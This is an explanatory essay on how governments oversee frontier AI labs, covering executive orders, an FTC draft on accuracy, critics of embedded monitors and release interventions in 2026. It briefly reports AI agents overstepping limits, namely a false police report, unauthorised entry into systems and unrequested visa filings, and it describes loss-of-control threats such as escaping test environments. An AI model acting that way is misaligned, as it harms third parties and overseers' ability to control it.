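# Government Security Oversight of AI Labs Without Control Over What Models Say

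## What overseers of an AI lab can see, and what they can order

In government security oversight of AI laboratories, a state watches, tests or directs the companies that build the most capable AI models to guard against theft, misuse and accident. These companies, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. A government can oversee a lab from outside, by demanding documents and running tests, or it can place people inside and take rights over the company's decisions. Greater access and authority let officials do more about a stolen or dangerous model, but also about answers they dislike, because the staff, files and software behind a model's safety behaviour also shape how it answers questions about immigration or a president. The policy problem is how to give officials enough access and authority to protect security without letting them influence the model's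 answers.

### What a lab holds, and what could go wrong

A lab's most valuable possession is the files that hold its models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model produces useful output. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without paying to train it, and can train it further so that it no longer refuses requests, and the lab cannot recall the stolen copy.

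Training the weights takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips, as well as code, data and unpublished methods. A rival state that steals the methods skips much of the trial and error. A saboteur who tampers with the data might plant behaviour that nobody notices until much later.

Labs also run agents, which are models given tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and allowed to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent's mistakes can have effects beyond the text it writes. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that one of its models sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

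Discussions of what a state should guard against usually name four dangers. The first is cyberattack, because a model that can find flaws in software can find them for an intruder as well as for the owner. The second is biological weapons, where the worry is "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone who lacks the skill to make or spread a pathogen. The third, loss of control, covers systems that act outside the limits their developers set, from an agent that escapes a test environment to a future system that people can no longer correct or shut down. The fourth is automated AI research, the use of models to build their own successors. This happens before any product exists, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late.

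Outsiders have trouble establishing what happened in an incident. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. According to Infobae, he told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems had followed their instructions rather than acted on their own. He may be right, but nobody can check the claim without the logs, which is the plainest argument for giving some outsider access.

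### Access, authority and content

*Access* is the right to see a lab's systems, records, staff and models. *Authority* is the power to order, forbid or delay something. A government can have either without the other. An inspector with full access may be able to read every file but have no power to stop anything, and a minister who can veto a release may lack the access he needs to judge whether he should.

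*Content* is what a model says on questions of fact, value and politics, and the training choices that shape those answers. A *viewpoint directive* is an official order or request that a model favour, avoid or change a position on a contested question. Officials who cannot lawfully issue one may try *jawboning*, informal pressure on a company to do what the government could not lawfully order, or a *pretext*, a lawful reason given to hide an unlawful one. The usual first defence is an *enumerated remit*, a closed list of the subjects on which the overseer may act.

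The table sets out the powers an overseer might have, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the overseer does | Kind | Hold over content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | Demands logs, documents and testimony | Access | None directly, though records show how the lab shaped political answers |
| Test models | Runs a model on dangerous tasks, ideally before release | Access | None directly, though similar tests can measure political slant |
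| Attend meetings | Sits in on safety or board discussions | Access | Informal comment |
| Publish findings | Reports to the public or the legislature | Access, plus publicity | Pressure through reputation |
| Require a fix | Orders the lab to correct a fault | Authority | First formal hold, since the fix changes the model |
| Delay a release | Keeps a finished model off the market for a time | Authority | Strong, because the lab may trade changes for time |
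| Block a release | Forbids the release | Authority | Strong, but visible and easier to challenge |
| Choose directors | Appoints people to the board | Authority | Indirect and lasting |
| Direct training | Decides what the lab trains, and how | Authority | Complete |

An overseer's formal influence over what a model says begins with the power to require a fix. Developers fix a model by changing its training data, the signals that reward some answers over others in training, or the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before the user's words. The same changes can alter the model's politics. Officials who can decide what counts as a fault can include politically slanted answers, unless their remit rules that out.

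In practice, a monitor can influence a lab without ordering anything. If he remarks in a meeting that the model seems hard on the President, the lab has reasons to listen when the government that sent him also buys its products and investigates its accidents. The risk therefore depends on everything the government can do to the company, not just on the monitor's own powers, and on how easily he can pass word to the officials who hold the other powers.

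A power to delay a model's release may be a greater threat to its content than a power to block it. An official who blocks a model has to give a reason, which a court can examine, but an official who delays one needs only an unfinished test. During the delay, the lab loses sales to its rivals and the official loses nothing. If each week of delay costs the lab an amount *c*, and officials can plausibly hold the model for *w* weeks, then a lab that believes a concession would end the delay gains by making any change that costs it less than *c* × *w*. Rewording a system prompt costs next to nothing, so even a short delay is enough to make it worthwhile. Neither side has to propose the bargain, because a lab that knows the officials' views can adjust the model before submitting it, which leaves no order for a judge to review. The argument depends on the lab believing that its model's political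 answers affect the wait. A fixed deadline, after which the lab could release the model unless officials gave a written security reason, would remove much of the leverage.

Governments and their advisers have mainly discussed three vehicles for these powers:

- An **embedded monitor** is a government official or government appointee who works inside the lab. The job needs the right to read, test and attend. Whether it should also include power to require fixes or delay a release is a matter of dispute.
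- A **special share**, or golden share, gives a government consent rights over named company decisions whatever the size of its stake. A consent right is a right to block a decision by refusing approval. The vehicle therefore starts with authority, and may bring very little access.
- An **outside auditor** is a private body that examines the lab and reports what it finds. If its researchers work inside the lab with access to its systems, they are **embedded evaluators**. They command nothing. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, in which six technology companies voluntarily promised internal controls and outside audits, relies on this vehicle.

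### The government as customer: Executive Order 14319

The fear that a government would use its position to change a model's politics has a basis in actual policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It lets federal agencies buy a large language model (a model that generates text in reply to prompts) only if its developer followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual prompts truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

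The preamble to Trump's order contains some fair complaints. An image generator that changes the race or sex of the Founding Fathers has made a factual error, whatever one's politics. But the order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and defines it to include incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Those ideas are contested but have a research literature behind them, and discussing them sympathetically is not in itself a factual error. As worded, the neutrality principle would also apply to a conservative slant, though its only example comes from the left.

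The order covers only federal purchasing, and it includes an acknowledgement that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance, which had to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights where practicable and make exceptions as appropriate for national security systems. But if an agency cancels a contract for noncompliance after giving the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem, it can charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. The order also gives vendors no rights they could enforce in court if an agency applied it unevenly.

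In the table's terms, this is a power to require a fix that the government holds as a customer. Any customer may decline a product, but these two principles apply to how a developer builds the model. A lab that trains one model for all its customers would be building every customer's copy to the government's terms, unless it made a separate version for federal use.

### The FTC's proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

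A year later the FTC proposed to reach the private market directly. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, had given the agency 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months, as Moriarty points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). After its commissioners voted 2–0, the FTC announced its draft on 1 July 2026 and invited comments until 31 July. The formal notice, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 7 July.

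The legal theory starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC finds deception where a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to the consumer's choices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the FTC argues that AI companies have promised, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, and it quotes the companies' own marketing as evidence. On this theory, customers therefore expect accuracy, and a company that quietly trains its model towards some other goal has misled them, whatever its motive.

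The FTC's main example, quoted in a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Few people would defend that, but the FTC's theory could also count avoiding controversial topics and limiting the company's legal exposure as steering, according to the National Law Review. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, Reuters, 2026) reports that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may violate Section 5. Complying with a state anti-discrimination law would not excuse them. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law and argues that federal law overrides such statutes where the two conflict.

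A company can escape liability by disclosure, but the disclosure must "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible", according to the draft as quoted in the National Law Review. The more the disclosure contradicts what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be. A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later marketing obscures. In effect, the company would have to keep telling customers that its product does not aim to give the best answer. Few marketing departments seem likely to agree to that, and dropping the training choice would often be cheaper.

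The FTC makes some exceptions. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations, do not violate Section 5 by themselves, but a company may not misstate how often they occur. The news outlet SAN reports that the FTC also does not plan to stop companies from imposing limits that prevent cyberattacks, and that it accepts that no reasonable consumer expects a model to produce material that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, such as child pornography.

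The cybersecurity exception matters most here because in it the government itself separates a security limit from an ideological one. It does this by naming a category, which works for a refusal to write malware. But neither exception, as SAN describes them, plainly covers a refusal to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, which withholds truthful information for a reason other than accuracy. A lab could reply that it refuses openly and so deceives nobody. That seems a good reply, but the lab would be making it to the same agency that wrote the list of exceptions.

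### The objections

The comments came from across the political range. The fullest attack came from the technology policy group TechFreedom. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the FTC's authority over speech covers only commercial speech, roughly speech that proposes a transaction, and that a chatbot's answers mostly fall outside it. They cite the FTC's response to a 2004 petition against the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news. They also argue that encyclopedias promised far more than AI companies do. In 1922, for example, the *Encyclopedia Americana* claimed freedom from political or religious "bias of any kind". When the FTC did act on claims about a publication's contents, the claims concerned health and were easy to disprove. In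 1967 it pursued Rodale Press for advertising that readers of its health encyclopedia could prevent most diseases.

Szóka and colleagues base their constitutional argument on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media feeds, in which the Supreme Court held that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance of ...". They conclude that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. They also argue that the disclosures the FTC wants would be unconstitutional compelled speech.

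Moriarty reads the draft more narrowly. He writes that its rhetoric suggests the FTC will sue over left-leaning answers, but its legal analysis applies to statements *about* models, not statements *by* them. On this reading, a company may still build a "woke" chatbot as long as it does not claim the opposite. He objects that the FTC treats every AI product as carrying an implied promise of freedom from ideology, which puts the burden of disclosure back on every developer. He doubts that this is consistent with the FTC's own decision in *International Harvester*, where the commissioners refused to treat pure omissions as deception because the concept of deception would then have almost no limits. Sayyed (2026), in a separate comment, also thinks the implied promise departs from the FTC's settled policy on deception, but he considers the distinction between deliberate steering and hallucination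 sensible and wants the FTC to keep it.

Which of these two readings fits a case better depends on the evidence. If a company advertises a politically neutral chatbot while its training documents contain instructions to favour one party, the FTC could prove deception from the advertisement and the documents without ruling on a single answer. TechFreedom's argument looks weakest in that case. Without the advertisement and the documents, the FTC would have to infer a promise from the nature of the product and a breach from the model's answers, and it could find the breach only by comparing those answers with its own view of the truth. Most real cases would probably look more like this second one. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that the agency has no test to separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

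Other commenters challenged the idea of accuracy itself. ACT, an industry group, observed that the "best output" of a creative-writing tool differs from that of a child's assistant or a health application. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Beaudet, commenting for the Digital Chamber, gives the example of a facial recognition system that needs further training to work equally well on black and white faces. Such training reduces bias and makes the product more accurate.

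The Future of Free Speech (2026) warned that liability for undefined "ideological objectives" would turn the FTC into a speech regulator. The Cato Institute shared the FTC's worry that state laws would silence lawful expression but had reservations about the authority the agency invoked. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. The objection most relevant to lab oversight came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that such a vague policy would make it easier for officials to jawbone developers, or pressure them informally. Officials can do this by citing an undefined offence, without prosecuting anyone.

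The FTC had not made the statement final by early September 2026 and had given no date for doing so, according to PYMNTS. No final version appears to have followed. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the agency means to apply existing law, but companies still have reason to act on it. While the statement was still a draft, lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to consider reviewing their governance of model training and content moderation.

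The same agency is now investigating the labs over security. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents had entered corporate and government systems without authorisation. The demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered marketing materials as well as incident records, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. All of this has a good security reason, and a consumer agency would ask for marketing materials in any deception inquiry. No public evidence shows the FTC using the investigation to press either company about political answers. But the FTC would also need marketing claims and training records to bring a case under the accuracy theory, and it can obtain some of them with the weakest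 power in the table. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

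## The case against placing government inside the labs

Some critics think no safeguard could make it acceptable for the government to have a board seat, shares or a monitor inside a lab. The main versions of this case come from free-market organisations, and two respond to proposals for public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill in June 2026 that would give a public fund 50% of the voting shares in US AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed that each leading lab contribute 5% of its equity to a similar fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The critics' arguments also apply to monitors, because they concern what officials do once they have an ongoing connection to a company whose product is speech.

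### Broadcasting, airlines and public shares

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases his case on the history of communications regulation. Over the past century, the US government owned the airwaves, licensed the stations that used them, and controlled prices, market entry and content. Thierer says this protected regional and national monopolies and left consumers with fewer new options.

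He takes his explanation from the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance has to rely on the existing companies to deliver it. The commission therefore comes to treat their interests as the public's. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it.

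Capture of this kind would make an overseer too soft on a lab, but it could also make the lab easier to bully over political answers, because a company that owes its protected position to officials has more to lose by annoying them. Thierer expects AI firms to compete for official favour and then use it to keep rivals out.

His more direct example is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters to serve "the public interest". Thierer says that its chairman, Brendan Carr, has threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about President Trump. The Communications Act expressly denies the FCC any power of censorship, so the example is evidence against relying on a similar clause in a new statute to restrain a lab monitor. A defender of monitors could reply that "the public interest" is a very vague remit, and that a monitor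 confined to model theft and cyberattack would have much less room to invent a pretext.

Thierer writes that "control points will multiply" if the government takes stakes in AI companies or demands partnerships with them, and that choices about model design and acceptable outputs will become political decisions. He prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. A rule that applies to every company gives officials fewer chances to bargain with any one of them.

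In *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, the technology trade association NetChoice argues that a public stake in the labs would give the state "a backdoor remote control over the outputs". In its view, officials would use their financial leverage to pressure the labs, and this would affect what AI models tell people who rely on them for news, history and law.

The control a stake gives depends on its size and its votes. Sanders's bill would give the fund enough votes to influence who sits on the board, which appoints the people who decide how to train the model. A 5% holding would bring far less formal power. But NetChoice also argues that a government with money in today's leading labs gains from protecting them against new competitors, which applies even to a small stake. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of that company alone would be worth about $42.6 billion. An owner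 with that much invested might also hesitate to publicise a security failure. Neither problem arises with a monitor who holds no shares, so NetChoice's case against such a monitor has to rest on jawboning.

### Power without criteria, reasons or appeal

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute complains that nobody has said which agency judges whether a lab has kept its commitments, or what would count as breaking them. The executive can already declare a model dangerous without meeting a set threshold or publishing its reasoning, and the company cannot appeal. A president could therefore punish a lab for lawful speech while claiming that its product is risky or that the company has failed to cooperate.

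Londoño says this leaves companies no way to bring the government's action before a court. That goes a little far, since Anthropic has been in litigation over another government decision, its designation as a supply-chain risk. But a company does have trouble challenging the government's reasons when it hasn't been told them.

Londoño's complaint would require a different remedy from Thierer's. Congress could address it by providing criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal, and he asks for limits on government as urgently as for limits on AI. His argument is a strong objection to a monitor who answers only to the White House, but a much weaker one to a monitor whose powers Congress has defined. Parts of it read like a specification for a statute defining those powers.

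### The same fear under two presidents

Republicans made this case when a Democrat was president. In a December 2024 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden administration of using its inspections of AI models as a route to censorship. The Senate Commerce Committee similarly warned lawmakers to remember the history of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) when they consider new agencies for AI, whoever is president. Congress created CISA with wide bipartisan support to protect national security, but the committee wrote that the Biden administration turned it into "an unaccountable censorship agency" that focused on social media.

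The charge against CISA is partisan, and its defenders would describe the same work as protecting elections from false information. Whoever is right about CISA, the argument is that an agency with a security mission can decide that certain speech threatens security, and its remit then grows without any vote in Congress. The critics of Trump's policies in 2026 fear the same process. Londoño's examples cover both parties. He imagines one government punishing a model for being "too woke" and another punishing a model for spreading misinformation.

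If one party gives the government power over AI labs, its opponents inherit that power when they win office. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi quotes a commenter who joked that Trump's White House would seize control over AI releases, lose the next elections and leave Bernie Sanders to regulate the models.

### Broken limits and self-censorship

Critics tend to conflate the claim that officials will break whatever limits the law sets with the claim that labs will censor themselves even if officials obey those limits. The two claims require different evidence and different remedies.

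If officials exceed their limits, other people can identify the violation. For example, if a monitor responsible for cyberattack risks asks why a model answers questions about abortion as it does, an employee can record the question, and a court or an inspector can examine it. Critics cite the FCC and CISA as evidence that such overreach happens. A law that made it rare, or at least brought consequences for the official, would largely answer this claim.

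A government monitor's presence may lead a lab to censor itself without leaving any record. Even if the monitor never mentions politics, the lab's managers may choose the system prompt less likely to offend the administration, because he reports to it and it decides on their export licences and federal contracts. A ban on viewpoint directives would not prevent this, since the monitor has broken no rule. The remedy would have to reduce what the lab stands to lose, for instance by keeping the monitor's reports from the officials who control contracts and exports.

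In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing unit, now called CAISSI, examine their models before release, with safeguards reduced or switched off. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* suggests they signed because they had watched the Pentagon try to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That may be right, but labs also voluntarily submit models to Britain's AI Security Institute, and thezvi says they do so because they find the tests useful.

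A lab that fears export controls and subpoenas already has reason to censor itself, even without a government monitor in the building. Critics who count self-censorship against the monitor therefore need to show that he would make it worse. The most plausible way is by giving officials more information. Officials outside the lab see only the model's answers and often can't tell whether the lab chose them deliberately or they were an accident of training. A monitor who reads the training documents can tell, so the lab would find it harder to quietly ignore officials' preferences. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be, and it would be hard to measure because labs constantly retrain their models for other reasons.

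### What officials did in 2026 without a seat

Supporters of placing government inside the labs reply that rejecting a statute doesn't keep the government out. Between April and October 2026, US officials repeatedly intervened in the release of AI models without a monitor in the labs, a share in them or a new law.

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April. The model could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of important software, so the company gave it only to a limited group of organisations. It then proposed to add about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that an administration official said on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan. The government objected partly on security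 grounds and partly as a customer, because Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve more users without slowing down the government's own work. Officials named no legal basis, and thezvi doubted that they had one, but Anthropic complied.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on early access to new models. It encourages but doesn't require developers to share models with the government before release, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group (2026).

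At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that Tuesday. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

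Commerce did not publish the order, so its legal basis is partly a guess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The Act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The order reached foreign nationals inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving them a controlled item as exporting it. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from that rule because of its cost to American business.

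Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement by letter on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

In June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI released the model widely on 9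 July, after further testing by CAISSI.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", citing the order of 2 June and saying the testing was voluntary. By this account, the government had made no decision that OpenAI could appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the release, and said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. This is close to the bargain that a power to delay releases encourages, though no public evidence suggests that the changes concerned political answers.

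Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on advanced AI. His role on the task force is to handle the government's relationship with the labs. In an interview published on 19 October, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his account of the June events, in which Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and within two hours it was under export controls. Anthropic's June statement mentions no such refusal and calls the affair a misunderstanding.

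Michael also objected to the values in Anthropic's models. SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것* reports that he criticised the company for letting its model Claude end conversations with abusive users, and said the Pentagon would not use Anthropic while moral principles of that kind were built into the software. He tied this objection to Pentagon purchasing, not export controls. But the lab hears about both from the same official, and has to guess whether he will keep the two separate.

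### Informal power or any foothold

Michael also opposes government stakes in AI companies. Asked about public ownership on 16 September, he said "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Thierer and NetChoice would agree with him. But a month later, Michael defended export controls as a way to discipline the same companies. The government can still be involved in decisions about releases without owning shares.

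Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst who thinks a pre-approval system would be a bad idea, nevertheless argued after the Mythos refusal that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. thezvi adds that companies cannot plan around such decisions, and blames them on years of refusing to legislate. Anthropic asked for a transparent statutory process, "grounded in technical facts", for blocking unsafe models. The suspension was also a crude remedy for a narrow problem. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for an option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

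The critics can answer that the same events show officials getting around limits. The June order disclaimed mandatory preclearance, yet within a month a cabinet secretary was reportedly warning a company not to release a model without approval. That is a fair point, but an executive order is a weak limit, since the president who signed it can change it. The export-control directive is better evidence for the critics. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, Commerce stretched a power that Congress had written with weapons of mass destruction in mind to cover a commercial chatbot. But Commerce acted by private letter and without detailed reasons, so its conduct is weak evidence of how officials would behave under a statute that required them to publish and defend their reasons.

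None of the interventions is known to have changed how a model answers political questions, so they are evidence about arbitrary power and only indirectly about censorship. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence against that, because it suggests officials were worried about any model that capable.

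On balance, the events of 2026 seem to favour bounded power over informal power, provided that the statute creating a monitor also limits the other ways officials can put pressure on the labs. It could, for example, require a written reason and a deadline for any order that delays or withdraws a model, whichever department issues it. If the statute only created a monitor, officials could still use private letters and phone calls, and the critics would be right to count the monitor as one more source of pressure. Even the broader statute would not cover a phone call that officials later describe as voluntary.

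## The case for government monitors whose powers are limited by statute

Supporters of limited public authority argue that a lab could harm people who never deal with it, for example through an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power grid. Those people cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy the lab's products. A company racing its rivals has reason to underrate such risks, and only a government can compel it to open its files or wait. These supporters accept much of what critics say about censorship, so they want Congress to specify by statute which dangers officials may act on, what evidence they need and who can overrule them.

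### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan of this kind, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department suspended his company's models. He writes that Anthropic had previously backed disclosure laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thinks Mythos has since removed any doubt about the danger of cyberattack, and that biological risks may soon follow. He now wants the government to regulate the most capable models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

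A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei wants limits on both governments and companies because he worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either.

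OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the main difference as the government's power to block a release under Anthropic's plan, which OpenAI's evaluator lacks. It also warns that policymakers have yet to build most of what OpenAI's regime would need, including its assessors. Anthropic's plan has a similar problem, and the company concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

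### Who tests, who decides and on what standard

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) is a policy paper, though Amodei calls it a legislative proposal. It presents the blocking powers as options for lawmakers to combine. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

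Each company would test its own models first and publish the results. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and question the company, then state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's main claims. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could eventually do this job. To stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

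The agency could seek a remedy only if it found one of four violations:

- The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards active.

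Under the option Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own view of how dangerous a model is. It could pursue fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected any violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Another option would require the agency to sue for any of these remedies. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could also challenge remedies through expedited judicial review.

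The fourth violation provides a strong safeguard, because an official who dislikes a model would need somebody else to find it dangerous. The second and third provide weaker ones, because the agency itself might judge whether an evaluator was qualified or had enough time, and neither question requires evidence about the model. An official looking for a pretext could insist that the evaluator needed another month. Congress could remove most of this discretion by setting the evaluator's minimum time and access in advance.

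Anthropic also proposes that no developer be helped or harmed on grounds unrelated to its evaluation record or to capabilities in the four risk areas. That would protect a lab that officials singled out over its model's politics. It would offer less protection if officials pressed every lab for the same change, since all would be treated equally. The safeguards do not mention political answers, so the statute would need a separate provision banning viewpoint directives.

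A closed list of risks can also weaken safety, as Amodei himself acknowledges in a footnote. He recalls that under Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, most of the effort sometimes went into requirements that mattered little, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Anthropic therefore expects the covered risks to change over time. But the list would restrain the agency much less if the agency could add risks on its own.

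A federal list would not bind the states either. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes a rigorous federal one. Even then, the company would support overriding them only in the functions the federal law took over. A state could still pursue a lab over bias or accuracy under its own statute.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

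The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give officials broad access without saying how they should use it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed, potentially including code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

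| Question | Anthropic's framework | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers? | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, automated research | Loss of control, weaponisation, infrastructure, AI deception, and erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets |
| Who tests? | The company, then an outside evaluator | The Energy Department, with third parties where feasible |
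| What can stop a release? | An unresolved violation from a list of four | Failure to take part or supply material |
| On what safety standard? | Significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards | None stated |
| What appeal? | A court, under several options | None stated |

The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as barring release until a model meets them. A developer complies by participating and supplying information, so a dangerous model could go on sale once its developer had done both. A department could also use its power to request information to delay a harmless model, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no limit on repeated requests.

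Including civil liberties in Congress's list of dangers is also risky. One official might decide that a model erodes them by declining to voice conservative opinions, and another that it does so by repeating racial stereotypes. Either could then demand the training data that shaped those answers and claim to be studying a listed danger.

The security blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill formally gives the department no regulatory power, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly grow. The bill's text is consistent with that prediction, since it would require the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The department would also develop options for superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization".

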